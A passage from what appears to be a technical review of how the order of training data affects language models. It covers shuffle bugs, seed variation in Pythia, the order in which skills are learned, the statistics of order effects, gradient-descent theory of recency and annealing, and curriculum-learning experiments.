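Here $\oplus$ compares two strings of binary digits and gives 1 wherever they differ, $F$ is a scrambling function, and $k_j$ is the key for round $j$. Each round is reversible given its key, so no two indices end up in the same place and every item still appears once. But neighbouring indices now go to places with no obvious relation to each other. The jump in training loss did not recur. *Training Marin 32B* (2025) attributes the jump to the old permutation without qualification and describes the new one as a complete fix.

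The faulty shuffle's effect on the finished model is harder to determine. The second attempt had better held-out losses and averaged 65.2 across 19 benchmarks, against 63.0 for the first. However, the team had also replaced some of the mathematics data, because the first attempt had accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also added educational Python code partway through the second attempt. The largest gains were in mathematics and code, with GSM8K rising from 54.7 to 69.1 and the programming test HumanEval from 29.3 to 42.7. The new data could explain much or all of the improvement. A weak permutation can therefore change which text the model gets at a given point in the run, but its effect on ability can't be cleanly estimated from these two attempts.

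### Fifty runs with different seeds

Pythia is a family of models of different sizes that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released with many checkpoints from each run. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of fifty runs including the originals. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens of English text in 143,000 steps. The copies of each size used the same settings but different seeds.

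Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Results were also similar on tests for seven kinds of linguistic information inside the models, such as parts of speech and named entities. Most models went through the same phases of training at similar times. For example, the 70-million-parameter models reached the last of four transitions in their parameter statistics at about step 94,000, with a spread of 2,500 steps.

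Individual answers varied much more than average scores. The team measured agreement between each model and the original run of the same size using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 from around step 10,000. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models disagree on 37.5% of questions, even if their scores are almost the same. Some of this disagreement is probably guessing, since these are small models, and stronger ones would agree at least on the questions they can answer. Even so, neither of Hubinger's extremes of path dependence describes the result well, because overall ability barely varied while individual answers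 varied a lot.

Measures of gender bias, the closest thing to a disposition that the study tested, also varied considerably between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small and unreliable tests rather than to real differences between the models. They may be right, but then the study provides little evidence about whether dispositions survive a change of seed.

In two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, the loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. Their parameter statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell, but the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final result reliably. So a seed can occasionally make a large difference. None of the forty smaller runs failed this way, so the risk may grow with model size, though two failures are too few to establish a trend.

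None of these differences can be attributed to the shuffle alone, because each seed also changed the starting parameters. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection page lists six more models of 160 million parameters, three with only the data seed changed and three with only the starting parameters changed. They would allow a direct test, but van der Wal and colleagues did not analyse them. For now, the variation across all fifty runs is a rough upper limit on the effect of a new shuffle at these sizes.

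The comparison with the original run has a further problem, but only at the two smallest of the five sizes. Pythia Paths, an unsigned note on the released models, reports that the original 14- and 31-million-parameter models trained on a version of the corpus with duplicate documents removed, while the nine newer copies used the full version. EleutherAI's list agrees, with models marked "deduped" in the place of the originals at only those two sizes. Agreement at these sizes therefore partly reflects a difference in data.

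Repeated pretraining runs of larger models are rare. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that another team trained on 210 billion tokens each, but that team has not released the checkpoints.

### An order of learning without an order of data

Even when the text arrives in random order, models acquire skills in a fairly regular sequence. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this on checkpoints from ten models in the OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 91 short tasks. The 53 simple ones included copying a string, making a noun plural and naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple operations, such as translating a word into French and then writing it in capitals.

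A skill counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%. The team ranked the skills by when each model learned them and compared the rankings for every pair of models. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings, then extracting facts from a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic, world knowledge and multi-step arithmetic came later.

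In 54 of 76 cases, a combined skill emerged no earlier than either of its component skills, and in three it emerged before both.

Correlations between model families were as high as those among the Pythia models, so a shared data order does not explain the similarity. According to Pythia Paths, Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same batches in the same order. Yet Olmo 3 7B and Crystal, a code-oriented LLM360 model, correlated at 0.92, and Amber, a model from the same family as Crystal that trained mainly on natural language, correlated with Pythia 12B at 0.90. The order of learning evidently stays similar even when the shuffle, the mixture and the model all change. Liu, Sun and colleagues also cite a study in which mathematical skills emerged in an order similar to a school curriculum, although the training data was in random order.

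The seed experiments are consistent with this. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of every size began to answer better than chance at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Earlier research found that induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form at about the same point.

The strong result depends on how one defines learning a skill. When the team instead used the point at which a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, and the lowest pair was below 0.1. Liu, Sun and colleagues reasonably argue that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. The team also ranked all the skills a model never learned as tied for last. If several models fail at the same hard tasks, these ties raise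 the correlation without showing anything about the order of learning. The study covered at most the first trillion tokens of each run, so it cannot show whether the order changes when developers add curated data late.

A model trained on shuffled text still follows a kind of curriculum. Learning common and simple patterns reduces its loss early in training, and harder skills build on those patterns. This leaves open whether a developer can do better by also sorting the text.

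### The largest of many order effects

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, tested deliberate changes to data order and then repeated the tests of those that seemed to work. Their preprint covers 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, here competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. The results therefore apply to pretraining only by analogy, and no other group has yet confirmed them.

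For each pair of skills, such as algebra and combinatorics, the team trained one model on the first skill and then the second, one in the reverse order, one on both mixed together, and one on each skill alone. The central comparisons used a 7-billion-parameter model, 622 training problems per skill and three seeds. The score was the share of correct answers to 120 new problems per skill, with four attempts at each.

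The original sets had 962 algebra problems and 622 calculus problems, so reversing the order also changed the length of the final stage. When the team made the sets equal in size, it found the opposite ranking of the orders.

The team treats each result as a true value plus random noise, $Y(r) = \mu(r) + \varepsilon_r$, where $r$ is a "recipe", meaning a particular order and arrangement of the data. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and each recipe gets $k$ runs, the smallest true difference that a comparison will reliably detect is

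$$\delta = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

The factor 2.80 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% false-alarm rate. The team assumed a $\sigma$ of 0.0234 for a single run, so with three runs per recipe it could detect a difference of about 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points of accuracy.

The largest order effect among the six pairs of skills was 0.062, between algebra and combinatorics. It was above the threshold, and many papers would have reported it as a finding. When the team repeated the whole experiment twice, the effect for this pair was +0.010 and −0.015. Two of the six pairs reversed direction between repeats.

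Choosing the largest of several results makes this likely. Even if all the recipes are equally good, the gap between the best and worst observed scores grows with the number of recipes, averaging about 1.1 $\sigma$ for two recipes, 2.5 $\sigma$ for six and 5.0 $\sigma$ for a hundred. The preprint proves that the expected gap grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ for $m$ such recipes. (It also states a stronger bound that adds this amount to any true difference, but the proof sketch does not support that bound, which fails when one recipe is far ahead of many equal ones.) If the recipes are equally good, a repeat of the whole search picks the same winner only one time in $m$.

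Within a single repeat of the experiment, 86% of the variation between seeds came from sampling the model's answers, a source of noise that a team can easily reduce by sampling more of them. But whole repeats differed from each other much more than this seed noise predicted. Chen and colleagues estimate that a pair chosen in advance needed a difference of 0.031 to stand out between single repeats, while the pair that the search had picked needed 0.144.

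### Mixing skills or training them in blocks

One effect of data order did hold up across skill pairs. Mixing two skills gave a combined score 0.048 higher than training on them one after the other, with a gain in 17 of 18 combinations of skill pair and seed. The score adds the accuracy on both skills, so the gain is about 2.4 percentage points per skill on average. Accuracy on the first skill was 0.043 higher with mixing, and on the second only 0.013 higher, so Chen and colleagues attribute 76% of the effect to the model forgetting the first skill while it trained on the second.

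Doubling the number of problems for a single skill from 311 to 622 raised accuracy on that skill by 0.046 on average, about twice the gain per skill from mixing.

The preprint also derives conditions under which order would make no difference. It considers a linear model and assumes that training on each skill continues until nothing more changes, and that the skills never require contradictory answers. Let $\delta_0$ be the gap between the starting parameters and parameters that solve both skills. Training on A removes the part of this gap that lies in directions covered by A's examples. If $P_A$ is the operation that picks out that part and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, the remaining gap is $(I - P_A)\delta_0$. Training on B next leaves $(I-P_B)(I-P_A)\delta_0$. Subtracting the result of the reverse order gives

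$$(I-P_B)(I-P_A)\delta_0 - (I-P_A)(I-P_B)\delta_0 = (P_BP_A - P_AP_B)\,\delta_0$$

The difference is zero if the two sets of examples cover perpendicular directions, or if one set covers everything the other does. With a single direction for each skill, the difference is largest when the directions meet at 45 degrees, where it can be up to half the length of $\delta_0$. A similar calculation shows that blocked and mixed training differ only because of what the model failed to learn in the first block.

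Real fine-tuning ends while the model is still changing, and large networks are not linear. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that the direction of an order effect can flip as training gets longer. In one run, the measured effect changed sign three times, which a comparison made only at the end of training would have missed. Chen and colleagues used the theory to predict the direction of order effects and say that it does not predict their size. Of the 26 predictions they registered before the experiments, 18 held up and five failed.

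Order had a much clearer effect when the data contradicted itself. The team split a set of mathematics problems in half and wrote the answers as numerals in one half and as words in the other. Both styles are correct, so the choice between them is a mild example of a disposition. Whether the halves were mixed or separated barely affected how many problems the model solved, but it changed the share of answers in the second half's style by 0.27. When both halves used numerals, the corresponding change was 0.005. The effect disappeared when the team added a note to each problem stating which style to use.

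A further test used a more artificial contradiction, adding 1 to every answer in one half of the data. With the halves mixed, the model used the second half's rule in about 41% of its correct answers. With the halves trained one after the other, it did so in 87%. The team then alternated short blocks from each half, varying block length 27-fold, and the share stayed between 41% and 45%. It rose to 49% when each half formed one unbroken block per pass through the data. In this setting, correlated stretches within a stage had little effect compared with fully separating the halves into stages. This is some reassurance about moderately imperfect shuffles, though the team constructed all the contradictions that produced the effect.

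### How many runs a claim about order needs

Rearranging the formula for $\delta$ gives the number of runs needed for each recipe:

$$k = 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With Chen and colleagues' value of $\sigma$, a developer would need four runs per recipe to detect a difference of 5 percentage points and 22 to detect a difference of 2 points. The right $\sigma$ for a large pretraining run is unknown, because almost nobody repeats one. Comparing two data orders with 22 runs each would mean pretraining a model the size of Beam 44 times. Researchers can therefore test small order effects only on small models. For large models, a single pair of runs is informative only if the difference is much bigger than a new seed would produce.

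## What the mathematics of gradient descent predicts about order

When repeated runs cost too much, the update rule still gives some guidance on which effects of data order to expect, because in simple cases we can calculate the exact result of every order.

### Two examples and one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$ and two training examples. Example A has loss $(x-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 1$, and example B has loss $(x+1)^2/2$, lowest at $x = -1$. Their gradients are $x-1$ and $x+1$. Training starts at $x = 0$ with learning rate $\eta$.

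A step on A moves the parameter to $\eta$. The gradient of B there is $\eta + 1$, so a step on B then moves the parameter to $\eta - \eta(\eta+1) = -\eta^2$. In the reverse order, the parameter ends at $+\eta^2$. The two results therefore differ by $2\eta^2$, which is 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.5 and 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.1. In both orders, the parameter ends on the side of the last example.

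The gap arises because the step on the first example moves the parameter before the software computes the gradient of the second. If both examples were in the same batch, their gradients would cancel and the parameter would stay at 0.

Whether the gap matters depends on the measure. The loss on B alone is $2\eta^2$ lower when B comes last, but the average loss over A and B is the same in both orders, because the final parameter values, $-\eta^2$ and $+\eta^2$, are equally far from 0. So two orders can produce different parameters but models that are equally good on average.

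Longer blocks have larger effects. With ten copies of each example and a learning rate of 0.1, training that alternates A and B ends at about −0.05, while training on ten A's followed by ten B's ends at −0.42. Random shuffles of the same twenty examples end on either side of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

### How much influence each step leaves

A slightly more general case shows how the influence of an example fades. Let the example at step $t$ have the loss $h(x - a_t)^2/2$, where $a_t$ is the value at which its loss is lowest and $h$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises away from that value. The update is

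$$x_t = (1 - \eta_t h)\,x_{t-1} + \eta_t h\, a_t$$

Each step moves the parameter a fraction $\eta_t h$ of the way towards $a_t$, and each later step keeps only a fraction $1 - \eta_s h$ of what was there before. After $T$ steps, the weight of the example from step $t$ in the final parameter is

$$w_t = \eta_t h \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_s h)$$

With a constant learning rate, an example's influence halves about every 69 steps when $\eta h = 0.01$ and every 69,000 steps when $\eta h = 0.00001$.

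The curvature of a large model's loss differs between parameter directions. If the loss is quadratic and all the examples share the same curvatures, the formula applies to each direction separately. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every direction, and $\eta h$ has to stay below 2 in the steepest direction or the steps overshoot by more each time. A rate that is safe there can make $\eta h$ tiny in the flat directions.

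In a run of 61,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the last 500 steps determine more than 99% of the final value in a direction with $\eta h = 0.01$. In a direction with $\eta h = 0.00001$, the first batch has 54% as much influence as the last. The recency effect is therefore much stronger in steep directions than in flat ones. Learning is also slow in the flat direction, where the final value still includes 54% of the starting value.

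### What annealing changes

Now suppose $\eta h$ falls linearly from 0.01 to 0 over the last 10,000 steps. A step with $u$ steps left has $\eta h = u/10^6$, and the later steps multiply its contribution by about $e^{-u^2/(2\times 10^6)}$. The product of the two is largest at $u = 1{,}000$, so the batch about 1,000 steps before the end has the most influence. The table gives each batch's weight in the final value, in parts per million.

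| Steps still to come | Constant rate | Linear annealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 3,660 | 100 |
| 500 | 66 | 441 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 607 |
| 2,000 | less than 0.001 | 271 |
| 3,000 | less than 0.001 | 33 |

About three-quarters of the weight falls on batches between 500 and 2,000 steps before the end. Annealing also averages over more data. If the batches differ only at random, the annealed result is as precise as a plain average of roughly 2,260 batches, compared with about 200 at the constant rate. A model can therefore improve during an annealing stage even when the data mixture stays the same.

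The same schedule does very little in a flat direction. If $\eta h$ starts at 0.00001, all 10,000 annealing steps together replace only 5% of the earlier value. The batches at the start of the decay have the most influence in any direction where $\eta h$ starts below 0.0001, or one divided by the number of decay steps. In the flattest directions, a batch's weight is nearly proportional to its learning rate, so adding up the learning rate over a phase measures the phase's influence well. In steep directions that sum is misleading, because later steps overwrite most of what earlier ones did.

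The schedule $\eta_t h = 1/t$ removes the recency effect in a single direction, because every example gets the same weight, $1/T$, and the final parameter is the plain average whatever the order. Even in this simple model, no schedule can do this for two different curvatures at once. Under the same schedule, the weights in a direction with twice the curvature grow roughly in proportion to $t$, so late data count more. In a direction with half the curvature, they fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so early data count more.

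### What random shuffling guarantees

Much of the mathematical work on data order compares independent sampling with random reshuffling. Independent sampling draws each example at random from the whole dataset, so it can draw the same example more than once. Random reshuffling goes through the whole dataset in a random order and picks a new order for each pass, or epoch. With as many draws as there are examples, independent sampling misses about 37% of a large dataset, while reshuffling uses every example once.

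HaoChen and Sra (2018), in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD after Finite Epochs*, proved a faster rate for reshuffling on strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. With $n$ examples and $T$ steps, the expected squared distance from the minimum is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{T^2} + \frac{n^3}{T^3}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors, compared with $1/T$ for independent sampling. After $K$ epochs, $T = nK$ and the last term is $1/K^3$. It falls below the $1/(nK)$ of independent sampling only when $K$ exceeds about $\sqrt{n}$, or 1,000 epochs for a million examples. For a single epoch, the bound does not even show that reshuffling converges.

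HaoChen and Sra also proved that, with a constant learning rate, any bound that improves on $1/T$ from the first epoch onwards must depend on $n$. Their counterexample, like the toy problem above, centres half the losses on one point and half on its opposite.

Later work weakened the assumptions. Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Random Reshuffling*, removed the requirements of small steps, bounded gradients and many epochs from the strongly convex case, and also derived results for unshuffled data. Safran and Shamir (2021), in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems*, showed that in the worst case reshuffling offers no significant improvement over independent sampling until the number of epochs exceeds the problem's condition number, which is its largest curvature divided by its smallest. The two directions in the earlier example, with half-lives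 of 69 and 69,000 steps, give a condition number of 1,000, so the improvement would take more than 1,000 epochs. In the proof, a learning rate high enough to make progress in the flat direction leaves too much noise in the steep one.

Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, settled a remaining worry, that reshuffling might be worse than independent sampling at realistic learning rates. For convex losses with curvature at most $L$, reshuffling has a guarantee at least as good for every learning rate below $2/L$ and any number of epochs. The guarantees differ in the noise term, which for reshuffling carries an extra factor of

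$$\min\{1,\ \eta n L\}$$

This factor is below 1 only if the learning rate is smaller than $1/(nL)$, which is minute for a large dataset.

In the toy problem, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one pass over twenty examples, half A and half B, the final parameter has a standard deviation of 0.12 under reshuffling and 0.23 under independent sampling. With a thousand examples, the figures are nearly equal, at 0.227 and 0.229, because the final parameter depends mostly on the last few dozen examples. A few dozen examples from a shuffled set of a thousand are almost the same as independent draws.

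These results justify shuffling as safe, but they give little reason to think it is the best order for a single pass over a huge corpus, because they compare random orders with each other and not with a curriculum. Liu's guarantee is also for a weighted average of the parameters over the whole run, whereas developers usually release the final parameters or a merge of a few late checkpoints.

### Predicting which source should come last

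The toy calculation extends to any smooth loss. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of two data sources at the starting parameters $\theta_0$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be their Hessians, the matrices that describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. After a step on A, the gradient of B has changed from $g_B$ to approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The two orders therefore end at

$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

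$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B$$

and their difference is

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

The expression in brackets is the commutator of the two steps. In the toy problem it equals −2, which gives the gap of $2\eta^2$. Order matters to the extent that training on one source changes the gradient of the other. The dot product of the commutator and the gradient of the target loss predicts which order is better for a particular purpose. A negative value favours A and then B.

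Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025) tested this in pretraining in *Commute Your Domains*. They trained a small GPT-2 model on equal shares of English and Russian. From each of four checkpoints, they ran 4,000 steps with more of one language and then 4,000 with more of the other, keeping each language's total the same as in an equal-share run. The language with the larger share at the end generally did better, and the other did worse. The improvements in loss were 0.019 and 0.029 at the earliest checkpoint and only 0.004 and 0.008 at the latest, on losses of about 3. The commutator gave the right direction at three of the four checkpoints, but its size estimates were noisy.

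The same analysis implies that whenever the commutator score for two sources is not zero, a small shift from mixing them towards training on one and then the other improves on the mixture. This does not necessarily conflict with the fine-tuning results in which mixed skills beat separate blocks, because the condition covers only small shifts and does not determine how long each block should last. It also assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the sampling noise in real batches.

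Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, turned the commutator into a method for choosing an order without trying both. In an instruction-tuning test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it picked the better order in 98.1% of 480 cases with one training step per source. With 20 steps per source, accuracy was 73.1%. On sources from a pretraining corpus, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,020 cases, accuracy changed with the number of steps as follows:

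| Steps per source | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
| 50 | 65.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. A local approximation should decline in this way, since the method computes the commutator once, at the start, and the parameters then move away from that point. Chen and colleagues point out that the decline may also occur because the measured "better order" becomes less repeatable as training gets longer.

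For three sources, the method found the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of 200 trials. It also ranked 85 programming languages as preparation for Python, and its order beat about 99% of 500 random ones, with one step per language. These tests all used far fewer steps than a pretraining stage. In the main language-model experiments, Sweeney also trained only 1–2% of the parameters, all in the last layer. A larger test on the last eight layers of the Llama model reached 80.9%.

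In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney used the same quantity, the commutator, to predict which outputs the order affects. For a 4-billion-parameter model, he used it to identify ten tokens that should account for most of the difference in loss between two orders. Giving those tokens less weight closed a median of 32% of the measured gap, while doing the same to equally common tokens with scores near zero made almost no difference. At least after a few steps, the effect of order is concentrated in particular outputs.

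### When to use the best data

The commutator compares two data sources over a short stretch of training. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the best schedule over a whole run with a fixed supply of good data. It responds to another team's finding that standard schedules lower the learning rate just as the best data arrives.

Their model is a linear regression on fixed features, trained in a single pass. All the data teaches the same underlying function, but the labels of poor data are noisier than those of good data. The curvature falls off across directions as a power law, $\lambda_j \propto j^{-\beta}$, so a few directions are steep and many are flat. Measuring training time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, they found that the excess loss at time $T$ is, up to constant factors,

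$$T^{-s} + \eta\int_0^T K(T-t)\,\frac{\sigma^2(t)}{b(t)}\,dt, \qquad K(u) = (u+1)^{-(2 - 1/\beta)}$$

The term $T^{-s}$ is what the model has not yet learned, and $s$ is smaller for harder problems. The integral is the noise that remains from the data, where $\sigma^2(t)$ is the label noise at time $t$ and $b(t)$ is the batch size. The function $K$ describes how fast old noise fades. In any one direction the noise fades exponentially, as in the toy problem, but it fades quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones, so the total across directions follows a power law. With $\beta = 2$, noise from 99 units of time before the end counts a thousandth as much as noise from the end.

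For a given batch-size schedule, the good data should go wherever $K(T-t)/b(t)^2$ is largest. One factor of $b$ appears because a bigger batch already averages out more noise, and the other because each step uses up more of the good data. If the batch size is constant, the best place is the end. If it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K(T-t)}$, the ratio is the same everywhere and placement makes no difference. Growing the batch has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so in this model a well-chosen annealing schedule can remove the reason for saving good data for the end.

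The best joint schedule depends on the problem. When $s > 1 - 1/\beta$, noise is the bottleneck, and the good data can go anywhere as long as the batch size drops while the model trains on it. When $s < 1 - 1/\beta$, the number of steps is the bottleneck, and the best schedule keeps batches as small as the hardware allows, puts the good data last, and enlarges the batches only near the end.

Zhu and colleagues used this theory to design a mid-training schedule called Drop-Stable-Rampup, which cuts the batch size when the curated data arrives, holds it low for a while and then raises it. They tested it over 108 billion tokens of mid-training on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. It averaged 51.5 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for a warmup-stable-decay schedule and 48.5 for a cosine schedule. In an earlier trial on curated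 data, cutting the batch size before raising it scored 49.1, compared with 47.7 for only raising it. On ordinary pretraining data, the cut did slightly worse, scoring 33.2 compared with 33.8. The theory predicts this reversal, because the cut helps only when the data becomes cleaner.

Even so, these experiments don't test where the good data should go, because every schedule put the curated data at the end and varied only the batch size and learning rate. Zhu and colleagues checked the predictions about placement in simulations of the regression model. That model also treats quality as a lack of noise, whereas real mid-training data differs from web text in subject and form. A language model may gain from seeing mathematics last because the test is on mathematics, an effect the equations leave out.

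### Where the theory stops

Most of the results so far assume plain gradient descent, but developers generally use optimizers such as AdamW. These optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, which changes the size of order effects. With momentum of 0.9, each step applies a tenth of the newest gradient, and later steps apply the rest. After 16 steps, the parameters have received about 81% of the first gradient's effect but only 10% of the last one's.

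Sweeney (2026) proved in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that, when the optimizer has memory, order effects over a short window generally shrink in proportion to the learning rate $\eta$, not $\eta^2$. Earlier batches then have more influence, the opposite of a recency effect, but only for a few dozen steps, until the delayed updates arrive. In a long run, this bias matters mainly for the last few dozen steps, which annealing makes very small.

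Data order can still affect close comparisons. Sweeney fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model for 512 steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each. At the lowest of the three reported learning rates, comparing one shuffle per mixture would give the wrong winner 16.5% of the time. At four times that learning rate, it would do so 43.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The commutator loses most of its predictive power under AdamW. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, its accuracy at 20 steps per source fell to 57.1%, and an exploratory version adapted to the optimizer reached 59.6% at 10 steps.

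AdamW also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are, which gives flat directions larger steps. The influence formula still applies if $\eta$ stands for the adjusted rate, but the gap between steep and flat directions narrows. If each parameter has its own curvature and its gradients grow with the square root of that curvature, as the noise does in Zhu and colleagues' model, a thousandfold difference in half-life would shrink to about thirtyfold. The recency effect would then vary less across the model than plain gradient descent implies.

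Another assumption is that the loss has a single minimum. In the toy problem, the two orders ended at −0.01 and +0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1. If both runs continue on the loss $x^2/2$, the gap of 0.02 shrinks by 10% at every step and soon vanishes. But if they continue on $(x^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima at −1 and +1, the gap grows by about 10% per step at first, and within a hundred steps the runs settle at opposite minima. The order of the first two examples then permanently decides which minimum each run reaches, even though the later data is identical. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so early data could matter in this way too. We can't tell from the formulas how often it does, which is essentially what the dispute about path dependence is about.

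Learning that builds on earlier learning is the hardest thing for these models to represent. In the influence formula, an example's weight depends on when it comes and on the learning rates, but not on which examples came before it. Zhu and colleagues likewise assume fixed features and list the lack of feature learning among their limitations. But a language model develops its internal features during training, and it may learn much more from a document about calculus once it can do algebra. The classical argument for an easy-to-hard curriculum relies on this kind of dependence, so only experiments that reorder real data can test that argument.

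## Experiments that reorder the same data: curricula against random order

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman made the classical argument for easy-to-hard training in 1993. His small recurrent networks learned an artificial grammar only if they saw simple sentences first or started with restricted memory. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave easy-to-hard training the name curriculum learning and described two possible benefits, faster training and a better final model. A curriculum could help a model reach a given score sooner without raising its final score.

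In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found that curricula for image classifiers helped mainly when training was short or many labels were wrong. Pretraining partly meets both conditions, because a model sees most documents only once and some web text is worthless.

Researchers have often tried curricula in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on 10 or 100 million words. Entrants sorted text by sentence length, complexity or variety of vocabulary, or put speech addressed to children before encyclopedia articles. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attempts and cites the organisers' finding that fixed curricula of this kind did not consistently help.

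### Three linguistic orderings over 300 billion tokens

The longest reordering runs are in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026). Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens each, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared two orderings at 1 billion parameters. The text came from the Pile, a collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources. Every run used the same 2,048-token sequences, so only the order differed.

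The baseline runs used a random shuffle. The others sorted the sequences from low to high by one of three scores:

- Age of acquisition is the average age at which people learn the words in the sequence.
- Word frequency is the average of a logarithmic measure of how common each word is.
- Verb variation is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A sequence with 100 verbs, 40 of them different, scores 4.

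Sorting by frequency therefore put rare words first, the reverse of what a teacher would do. The order still ran roughly from easy to hard for the models. On a sample of 100,000 sequences, the correlation between score and loss was 0.76 for verb variation, 0.73 for frequency and 0.62 for age of acquisition. Code and tables help to explain this, because they are fairly easy to predict and the scoring software scores words missing from its lists as zero.

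Elgaar and Amiri took 14 summary statistics of the parameters at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model, which divides a series of measurements into a few underlying states. With five states, the 14-million-parameter models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orderings. Models trained in frequency order spent longer in the second phase, and those trained on the other two curricula spent longer in the third. This extends the earlier finding that Pythia's phases survive a change of seed to changes in data order. However, the test covered only the smallest size and used coarse statistics that could miss differences in what a model has learned.

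The orderings did differ in stability. One measure was the gradient noise scale,

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t)}{\lVert G_t\rVert^2}$$

where $G_t$ is the true gradient at step $t$ and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t)$ is the total variance of the gradients computed from batches. A high value means that individual batches point in inconsistent directions. Random order gave higher values than the curricula for models of 14 to 70 million parameters, especially late in training.

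The other measure concerns the output head, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Let $p_i$ be its $r$ singular values, which measure how strongly it uses each available direction, scaled to add up to 1. The singular entropy is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i \log (r\, p_i)$$

Singular entropy is zero when the head uses all directions equally and rises when a few dominate. A small model's head has too few directions to represent every distribution over next words that language requires, and late in training it can come to rely too heavily on a few of them. Under random order, singular entropy rose sharply near the end for models up to 160 million parameters, and the small models' loss began to rise. The curricula avoided this spike. At 410 million parameters the orderings barely differed, and Elgaar and Amiri do not claim a lasting advantage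 from the 1-billion-parameter comparison either.

The benefit thus came largely from avoiding a late failure that affects very small models. It would not have appeared in shorter runs, because the orderings looked much alike at 10 to 60 billion tokens.

Elgaar and Amiri offer an explanation based on gradient variance, in which sorting delays the harder, noisier text. But their theorem bounds the error only early in a sorted run, before that text appears, whereas the measured gap in noise was largest late in training. They present the theory as motivation, not as an account of real pretraining.

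They also reversed the verb-variation order for one 31-million-parameter model. The reversed run's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower than the ascending run's for most of training, and the late advantage disappeared. Its singular entropy still ended well below the random run's. In this one pair of runs, direction affected accuracy, but sorting either way limited the damage to the output head.

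The effects on particular abilities were uneven. Elgaar and Amiri looked for items in BLiMP, a test of English grammar, on which an ordering differed clearly from random order. Ordering by verb variation raised accuracy on one kind of question formation by about 9 points on average across the five model sizes, with no gain at 410 million parameters. Frequency order lowered accuracy on phrases like "at most" by about 14 points on average, but it was 32 points behind random order at 70 million parameters and 3.5 points ahead at 410 million. These swings are large and the items were picked for their large differences, so the results probably include a good deal of noise.

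### Sorting by difficulty also sorts by source

These runs did not isolate the effect of difficulty, even though they used identical sequences. The Pile's sources differ in vocabulary and in how easy they are to predict, so sorting by a score changes the data mixture over time. Frequency order put much of the GitHub code and Stack Exchange questions early, medical abstracts near the middle, and general web pages late. Under random order, each source's share stayed nearly constant.

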